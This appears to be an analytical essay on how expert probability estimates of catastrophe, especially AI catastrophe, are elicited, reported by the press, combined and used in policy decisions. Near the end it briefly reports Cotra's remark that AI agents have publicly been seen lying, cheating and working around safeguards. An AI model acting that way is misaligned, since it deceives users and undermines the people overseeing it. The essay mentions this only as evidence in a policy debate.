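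### Objections from Switzerland

The PEGASOS project later applied the most elaborate version of SSHAC's procedure to earthquake hazard in Switzerland. Klügel, who worked for the Gösgen nuclear power plant, argued in 2005 that the project had failed to produce results useful for decisions. His employer had a stake in the outcome, since a higher hazard estimate can lead to expensive work on a plant, and he mentions the need to avoid unnecessary costs. His criticisms still deserve attention because some of them can be checked.

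He complained that the probability distributions from SSHAC's procedure were so flat that a decision maker would be like Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two bales of hay. He thought analysts could save a lot of effort by asking experts for a lower and an upper limit and treating every value in between as equally likely.

A flat panel distribution may mean that the experts knew very little, so it doesn't prove that the procedure was at fault. A reviewer would need the individual distributions to see whether each expert was unsure or the experts disagreed with one another. If they disagreed, the reviewer could look for the assumption that divided them.

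Klügel also says that SSHAC's procedure doesn't require a specialist who can turn experts' beliefs into consistent mathematics. That seems overstated, since Budnitz and colleagues expected the integrator's team to include someone who understood expert elicitation.

Klügel judges PEGASOS by principles he takes from Cooke, including that other scientists must be able to reproduce all the calculations and that decision makers must be able to trace every probability to a person or institution. He adds that the public should have the same information when the decision is a public one. Cooke's own published studies don't let readers match experts to their answers, because they list the names separately. Klügel even wants experts to be ready to defend their positions in court when a study could have very large financial consequences.

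His most specific complaint is about reproducibility. The PEGASOS experts' models of how shaking weakens with distance applied to mixed soil conditions, and the project then converted the results to a standard type of rock. Analysts define such rock by the speed at which shear waves travel through it. PEGASOS used a different speed from a comparable study by the Swiss Seismological Service, so the two studies' figures for "rock" described different ground. A reader who had every expert's answer but didn't know the two speeds couldn't tell how much of any difference between the results came from the experts and how much from the definition of rock.

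## How readers respond to one number and to many

An accurate panel report can still mislead the public, because most people will see only a sentence or two about it in the news. Supporters of a single estimate can argue that one number is easier to understand and harder to misreport. The 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts offers a way to check this, since universities and news outlets all summarised the same figures.

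### From the paper to the headlines

Saeri asked experts to estimate 24 risks separately under two scenarios, and reports 48 average probabilities. It did not ask for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of people judging each risk ranged from 34 to 163. At most 120 judged dangerous AI capabilities, and at most 84 judged weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri describes the averages as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing the risks.

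The paper's own highlights already left out some detail. They illustrate catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but don't mention that damage to things like privacy and democracy also counted. The headline of the first press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), contained no number. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) followed two days later. Axios published two stories in late July, the first of them *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and International Business Times followed with *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). The trade site CFO Dive also covered the study.

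| Source | Claim | What the claim leaves out or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland, 5 June | At least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI | The 10% applied to each of 18 separate risks |
| Axios, 24 July | A 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" for weapons, with mitigation | The two risks overlap |
| Axios, 27 July | A one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions" | These were two risks, and financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe |
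| International Business Times, 29 July | One in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities | The figure was an average probability, not a share of scientists |
| CFO Dive | 10% odds of catastrophic harm from rogue or weaponized AI | The estimates for these risks were about 21%, or 12% with mitigation |

In two of these sources, readers have to go past the opening claim to find the missing details. The university's release states that 18 of the 24 risks each passed 10%, and the second Axios story lists the two risks separately and defines a catastrophe in full.

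The university's opening claim is true but weak. If one person gave all the study's figures, their estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe would have to be at least 21.5%, the largest figure. It could be much higher, since 18 independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance that at least one happened. Saeri warns readers not to conclude that this combined chance is high, because the organisers didn't ask about it and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

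A reader of the first Axios story might add the two figures and get 24%, which would count some disasters twice because, as Saeri notes, an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under both risks. Axios also wrote that "the experts aren't hedging", but the survey required each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and the experts disagreed most about how many points to give catastrophe.

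The five risks that the second Axios story listed as having "the highest potential for catastrophe" were those with the highest average severity, not the highest chance of catastrophe. The list left out misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. Saeri reports that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by eight points to 9%, so without mitigation it must be about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information, which made the list. Readers worried about losing control of AI therefore missed one of the most relevant estimates in the study. Axios also said the chances stayed above 10% with mitigation, but the chance for competition between developers, another risk on the list, fell to 7%.

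The International Business Times headline presented an average probability as a share of experts. It suggests that about one in five were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out, which would produce an average of about 21.5%, but the average would also be 21.5% if every expert gave that figure. Coincidentally, 21.6% of the experts in the study named dangerous capabilities among their three top concerns. That figure doesn't support the headline, because an expert who was more worried about three other risks could still have thought this one likely.

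TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* described the survey as putting "hard numbers" behind a warning, a stronger description than Saeri's. Another short article, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, did better. It listed all three kinds of catastrophe in its first paragraph and soon made clear that the 10% applied to separate categories. It also reported that the experts' top concerns varied, with only 26.8% choosing the most common one, but it didn't mention how few experts had judged each risk.

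This coverage is some evidence for publishing an overall figure. The organisers didn't provide one, so other people made their own, and readers could get 10%, 12% or 20% from the same study. If the organisers had asked each expert for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030, journalists would have had less reason to produce their own figures, though they could still have turned an overall average into "one in five scientists".

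### How people combine several forecasts

People who follow the debate about AI see many forecasts and have to combine them in their heads. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig studied how people do this in eight experiments with 7,334 participants. People tended to average numerical forecasts but treated repeated verbal forecasts as if they added up. In one scenario, two advisers predicted whether a company's share price would rise. When both gave a probability of 60–69%, most participants settled on 60–69%. When both said that a rise was "rather likely", many participants concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". When both said "rather unlikely", participants moved towards "quite unlikely".

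The same pattern appeared with real events and affected what participants chose to buy. The American Council on Science and Health's *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?* describes additional data suggesting that the effect grew with the number of advisers and levelled off at about five. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that participants probably didn't think a second verbal forecast added more new information than a second number would have. The researchers tested several other explanations and found no strong support for any.

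Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, argue that the effect of hearing a phrase from two forecasters depends on whether it draws attention to the event happening or to it not happening. They asked 597 people in Britain and Ireland about the same share-price scenario and added two phrases to separate this effect from that of the size of the probability. On average, participants took "a chance" to mean about 42%, but they thought a rise more likely when two analysts said it than when one did. They took "not completely certain" to mean about 52%, but thought a rise less likely when two analysts said it.

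Two numerical forecasts of 30–40% also raised participants' estimates slightly compared with one, although the effect was weaker than with positive phrases. The experiment included no forecasts below 30%, so two forecasts of 1% or 5% might have a different effect.

These results matter for AI because much of the coverage describes risk in words instead of numbers. A reader who sees three articles in which experts warn of "a chance" of catastrophe could end up more worried than any of those experts, even if all three articles describe the same study. Readers who repeatedly hear from a sceptic that catastrophe is "not certain" could become less worried. Giving the number in each article should reduce both effects.

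Readers are sometimes right to become more confident, as when two forecasters each reach 80% from separate evidence. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl tested whether people recognize such cases. In their first study, 241 participants estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning after hearing forecasts from two scouts. In some trials each scout had watched a different player, so the second forecast added new evidence. In others both had watched both players, so the second forecast added little.

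Participants gave more extreme estimates when the scouts had separate evidence than when they shared it, whether the forecasts were in words or numbers. Earlier research had mostly found that people ignore shared evidence, but this experiment made the overlap very obvious. It is not obvious to a newspaper reader looking at forecasts from 272 AI experts, many of whom have probably read the same papers. Organisers could state how much of the panel's evidence is shared, which would discourage readers from treating each expert as an independent source.

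### Consensus, conflict and ranges

The best evidence on how people respond to statements of consensus comes from climate change. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran a randomised experiment with 10,527 people. Telling participants how widely scientists agree that humans are changing the climate raised their estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised their own belief in climate change by only about 0.06 standard deviations and had no clear direct effect on their support for public action.

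AI panels have no comparable consensus on catastrophe to report. Field's examples include estimates of 99% and practically zero. A panel could use a consensus message only for narrower claims that nearly all its members accept.

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict Aversion*, compared conflicting sources with vague ones. In an AI version, two conflicting experts would say 1% and 30%, while two vague experts would both say "between 1% and 30%". Across three studies, people generally preferred vague sources that agreed to sources that conflicted, and found the conflicting ones less credible, even when the information was equivalent. An organiser could therefore make a panel look more trustworthy by replacing its members' separate answers with one shared range. This would mislead readers if the experts were each confident in different answers.

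Ranges seem to do little harm to trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The topics included global warming and immigration, where the ranges are far narrower than for AI catastrophe. A range from one in a million to 37% might reasonably make readers wonder whether the experts know anything at all.

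Readers may also interpret a range to fit what they already believe. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they considered more likely. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Readers who already fear AI may take "1% to 30%" to mean close to 30%, while others may take it to mean close to 1%. Printing the median with the range, and stating that half the experts' answers fall within that range, leaves less room for these readings.

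### Experiments with forecasts about AI

Experiments that use forecasts about AI are rarer and mostly test something other than a panel's probability. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, randomly assigned Americans to read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. People who read the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060. According to ScienceBlog, participants came to expect automation a little sooner, but their support for measures such as retraining hardly changed.

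ScienceBlog also reports that the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job losses within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. The researchers suspect many people found 2026 hard to believe. If so, a striking figure may persuade fewer people than a moderate one, which would be a problem for an expert who believes the striking figure. But the experiment was about dates and jobs, and readers may treat a probability of extinction differently.

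*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The study measured which themes mobilise people, so it can't show whether a median or a spread of estimates communicates the risk better.

Arguments made in person may have a larger effect. Among 89 people who answered before and after a public event at Harvard, the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all lowered their estimates. Confidence rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same. The study had no control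 group, and people who attend such an event may be unusually open to its message, so the shift is a poor guide to how much a published report would change readers' estimates.

### Which formats have evidence behind them

The evidence favors a number with a range over the other formats an AI panel might use. The trust experiments suggest that readers tolerate the range, and the share-price experiments suggest that they draw less extreme conclusions from several numbers than from several phrases. The support is weaker when the experts form two camps, because readers may assume that most of the estimates are near the middle of the range.

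A count of experts whose estimates exceed a threshold resembles the climate messages, which people do absorb. It would also have given the International Business Times a real headcount to print. But whoever picks the threshold can control the impression readers get. If five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, an organiser can report that four in five see at least a 1% risk, or that only one in five sees a risk above 50%. Giving counts for several thresholds, chosen before the experts answer, would prevent this.

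The case for a chart with one dot per expert is less direct. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) found that people estimated probabilities more consistently from a set of dots than from a smooth curve, but each of those dots stood for an equally likely arrival time. On a chart of experts, as with LEAP's bands, the share of dots above a value isn't the chance of exceeding it, though readers used to charts like the bus one could easily think it is. Showing the experts' disagreement so plainly is honest, but it may make readers trust the panel somewhat less.

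These formats can fit into a couple of sentences. For the Delphi study, a press release could have said that the experts who judged dangerous AI capabilities (at most 120 of the 272) gave them an average 21.5% chance of causing over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society by 2030. The organisers could then have used the individual answers to add how many of those experts put the chance above 10% and how many put it above 50%.

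## When a decision needs one number

Morgan, who has elicited expert judgments on climate change and reactor costs, thinks it is generally better to show decision makers the range of experts' judgments than to combine them into one figure. Acting on a combined figure is tempting for an official who has to approve or refuse a precaution, because the official can't leave the question open as a newspaper reader can.

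### Running the analysis once for each expert

Morgan's main objection is that experts may be using very different models of how the world works, in which case the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. A lone expert may also have the right model. David Keith, who has run climate elicitations with Morgan, discussed this problem in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996). He was criticising *The Risk of Sea Level Rise* (Titus and Narayanan, 1996), in which twenty researchers gave probability distributions for different parts of a model and the analysts combined them into one forecast.

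Morgan is firmest about non-linear models, in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the input. Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the water rises by 1 metre. One expert expects a rise of 0.5 metres and another expects 1.3 metres. A model that uses their average, 0.9 metres, predicts no flood, although the second expert expects one. Pooling the experts' full probability distributions would keep the possibility of a flood in the calculation, but pooling each of a model's inputs separately would still mix different experts' views.

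A 2009 US Climate Change Science Program report, which Morgan led and Keith contributed to, described an alternative. If the experts' distributions overlap a lot, the choice of formula makes little difference. If schools of thought barely overlap, the report advises analysts to run the whole analysis separately for each school, so the decision maker can see whether the decision changes.

Morgan had used several experts in this way in the 1980s to study sulfur pollution from coal-fired power plants. Morgan, Morris and colleagues (1984), in *Technical Uncertainty in Quantitative Policy Analysis*, found that the views of leading atmospheric scientists produced similar estimates of what happens to the sulfur as a plume travels, so an analyst could have used almost any one of them. But estimates of the health effects varied widely depending on which health scientist the analyst asked.

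A collective range can also be narrower than the ranges of the people it is supposed to represent. CCSP compared the 90% range for the climate effect of aerosols in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with the ranges of 24 leading specialists. Even against a generous version of the IPCC's range, 13 of the 24 specialists gave a lower limit below the IPCC's, and seven gave an upper limit above it. Using the IPCC's range to plan for the worst case would have left out possibilities that many specialists took seriously.

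### Why someone has to combine the answers anyway

Even when experts disagree about sea level rise, a town can build only one sea wall. Titus and Narayanan note that coastal planners must weigh the cost of protection against the likely cost of failing to prepare, which depends on the probability that the sea will rise by a given amount. Regulators also need a single number when they apply a numerical safety limit. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. If some experts' estimates are above that limit and others are below it, the regulator still has to certify the aircraft or refuse.

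Choosing one expert is rarely a good way to get a single number. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) notes that, in decisions about evacuation and food bans after a release of radioactive material, any one expert's view will favour some stakeholders and harm others. An official who chooses one expert can therefore appear to be taking sides.

If the analyst doesn't combine the experts' answers, a reader who needs one number has to do it. The reader may average the answers, or remember only the most famous expert's answer or the most alarming figure. The analyst can do it better, because the analyst knows who misread a question and which experts rely on the same evidence.

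Morgan's approach works best when the separate analyses all lead to the same choice. When they don't, the official learns what the choice depends on but still has to make it. An analyst can publish both the separate results and a combined one.

### Five experts and three thresholds

Suppose a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of L. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the precaution saves p × L on average. It is worth its cost if

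p × L > C, or p > C / L

The panel's five members put the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The mean of their estimates is 21.2% and the median is 5%.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold (C / L) | Experts in favour | Using the mean | Using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05% | 5 of 5 | Act | Act |
| $2 billion | 2% | 3 of 5 | Act | Act |
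| $10 billion | 10% | 2 of 5 | Act | Don't act |

At a threshold of 0.05%, the official loses nothing by seeing only one number, because all five experts favour the precaution. At 2%, the mean and the median still lead to the same decision, but an official who sees only one of them won't know that two experts would reject the precaution.

If the threshold for action is 10%, whoever chooses between the mean and the median determines the decision. The same is true of any threshold between 5% and 21.2%. Real surveys can produce this problem too. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so an official with a 10% threshold would act on the mean but not on the median.

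The median amounts to a majority vote. In a panel with an odd number of members, it is above the threshold exactly when more than half of the experts are. Unlike the mean, it ignores how far above or below the threshold each expert is. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the expert who says 80% expects it to save $80 billion, a net gain of $70 billion. The expert who says 20% expects a net gain of $10 billion. The other three expect net losses of $5 billion, $9 billion and $9.9 billion. The average is a gain of about $11 billion, almost all of it due to the expert who says 80%.

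### When the mean is the right number

Expected-value reasoning favours the mean if the official believes that one of the five experts has the right model and that each is equally likely to be right. The official's own probability of catastrophe is then a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 1%, and so on, for a total of 21.2%. Refusing the precaution because three of the five experts are against it would be a mistake, since there is a one-in-five chance that the catastrophe is 80% likely.

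Equal weights are a strong assumption, but this decision doesn't need them. Suppose the official gives the most worried expert a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the other four, whose estimates average about 6.5%. The combined probability is

80% × w + 6.5% × (1 − w)

This passes 10% when w is about 4.7%, so the official should act if the most worried expert has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Whether the chance is that high is easier to debate than whether to use the mean or the median, and the panel could help answer it by examining that expert's reasons.

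The reasoning fails if the five answers are noisy versions of the same judgment. If all five experts have read the same evidence, and the 80% reflects a misread question or a preference for dramatic numbers, giving it a fifth of the weight makes the estimate worse. The median, or the geometric mean of odds (5.3%), would then be a better estimate, and the official should refuse. The decision at 10% depends on why the experts disagree, which the official can't tell from the five numbers alone.

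The calculation also assumes that a $100 billion loss is ten times as bad as a $10 billion one. A government that could not recover from the larger loss would have reason to act at a lower threshold.

When experts are split, the official can look for a smaller precaution. If a precaution removes only a fraction r of the risk, the threshold becomes C / (r × L). One that costs $5 million and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 0.05%, so all five experts would accept it while still disagreeing about the $10 billion precaution.

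### How AI risk models use experts' answers

SaferAI's models of cyber risk are meant to support decisions like these. They estimate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. If 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, with a 5% chance of success and $3 million of damage per successful attack, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage would be $120 million a year.

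Experts supply many of these inputs through the IDEA protocol. Because they give an estimate for each level of performance on a test, organisers can reuse their answers when a new system gets a score. The simulation produces a probability distribution for the total damage. Murray and colleagues want to be able to conclude, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a system scores above a certain level. A regulator or a developer could compare such a result with a limit set in advance.

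The simulation addresses part of Morgan's objection because it keeps each expert's answers together until the last step, but the final distribution is still an equally weighted mixture of the experts' views. SaferAI could also publish the total that each expert's answers imply, so that officials could check whether any single total would change the decision.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a model easier to correct. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no change, its makers know to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

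However, most existing AI rules don't require a probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it "could plausibly contribute" to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no probability threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling but doesn't define the term. The argument that a legal threshold needs one input is therefore stronger for aviation and for proposed AI rules than for these existing ones.

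### Scarce experts and missing outcomes

In a 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues explain why such models aren't ready to be relied on so heavily. The paper focuses on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI.

Few people know both the risk and AI well, but Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of AI to spread, so the shortage may ease. AI models could stand in for some experts, and workshop participants were keen to test this despite their doubts. But groups of human experts disagree with one another, so matching human estimates would not show that a model was accurate. Policymakers might also distrust a machine's estimate even if it were as good as a person's.

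A more basic problem is that nobody has records of AI catastrophes to check a risk model against, whereas an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that people build these models to avoid the events that would test them. The baseline is also becoming harder to measure, because as attackers adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with.

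Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they measure how much better novices do at a task, such as hacking, with access to an AI system. Analysts can compare the result with the experts' prediction for that step. They can also vary one input at a time. If the final risk estimate hardly changes, an error in that input matters less.

The inputs may also be correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, a model with ten has 45, and most current models assume no correlation. Suppose an attack has five steps, and there is a 50% chance that an AI system can do each one. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it can do all five is about 3%. If a system that can do one can do them all, the chance is 50%. If the threshold for acting is 10%, whether to act would depend on which assumption is used,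 even if every expert gave the same answers.

Models also cover only the scenarios that someone chose to include. Workshop participants warned that many models may therefore provide lower bounds on the risk, whereas a safety threshold calls for an upper bound. If a model puts the risk at 8% and the limit is 10%, the official can't conclude that the system is safe, because the omitted scenarios could easily add more than two percentage points. An estimate of 12% would be more informative if the inputs were sound, because adding scenarios could only raise it.

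Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models built on different assumptions. If the models disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Morgan gives similar advice about experts. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the available precautions in the same order. An official with a fixed budget could then choose the best precaution without knowing the size of the risk, but would need to know it to decide how large the budget should be.

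The paper also suggests averaging models, as weather forecasters do. But the method it cites weights each model by its predictive skill, and models of AI catastrophe have no track record from which to estimate that skill.

### Should these probabilities guide policy at all?

Some critics think that governments should not use extinction probabilities, however an analyst combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government has to justify costly restrictions to the people who bear them. A company that wants to release an open model, for example, is entitled to an explanation it can examine. They see three ways to justify a probability, and think that all of them fail for extinction from AI:

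1. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. Extinction from AI has no similar events, and animal extinctions or the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system.
2. A forecaster can calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of AI progress and politics.
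3. A forecaster can rely on personal judgment and point to a good record. But skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scores barely register errors about very rare events.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher under a logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under a squared penalty. The numbers are so large partly because luck affects the two scores differently when the events differ. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone will make, so the conclusion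 holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that aggregation helps, because forecasters may share biases. They suspect the bias is upward, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce these forecasts. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' aggregate numbers. They think better of the 2022 tournament because it published forecasters' reasons, but they found those reasons mostly speculative. The middle half of the AI experts' answers in that tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, a range that would straddle many thresholds.

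They also worry about the expected-value calculation. If L includes every human life that might ever exist, C / L is close to zero, and almost any precaution appears justified at almost any probability. Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could appear to justify stopping AI development. Even a small error in p then matters a great deal, and nobody can show that the actual error is small.

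Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead adopting policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In the five-expert example, this would mean choosing measures that even the expert at 0.1% would accept. This avoids the argument over the mean and the median, but it rules out the $2 billion precaution that three of the five experts want. A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that refuses a restriction on cost-benefit grounds is also making a judgment about p, even if it never states a number.

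Another commenter points out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which an overall probability of doom doesn't show. Suppose the expert at 80% thinks a safety rule would lower the risk to 79%, and the expert at 5% thinks it would lower it to 1%. The less worried expert has four times as much reason to support the rule. Panels that want to inform decisions should therefore ask for the probability with and without the measure, as in the MIT study, which included a scenario with pragmatic safeguards.

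Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI risk than Narayanan and Kapoor, but in her response, *Science and speculation* (2026), she expresses some sympathy for their rule. She compares science to a court, which excludes some useful evidence because its procedures have to work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. She thinks that if governments relaxed the norm that policy should rest on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

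Cotra objects that science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged, and AI changes much faster than the climate. A randomised trial by her colleagues at METR found that early 2025 AI tools seemed to slow experienced developers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools, some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI. Cotra thinks that in these conditions cautious norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed".

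Cotra hopes researchers can reach a consensus quickly enough to support serious technical standards, rather than concluding that governments should act on a panel's estimate of doom. She is hopeful because there are now AI agents to experiment on and thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Governments could base such standards on behaviour that anyone can test, without first agreeing on a probability of extinction. They would still have to decide how much to spend before the consensus arrives, and Cotra doesn't estimate how likely it is to arrive in time. One of the first commenters on her essay asked for that estimate and for her probability of human extinction before 2040.
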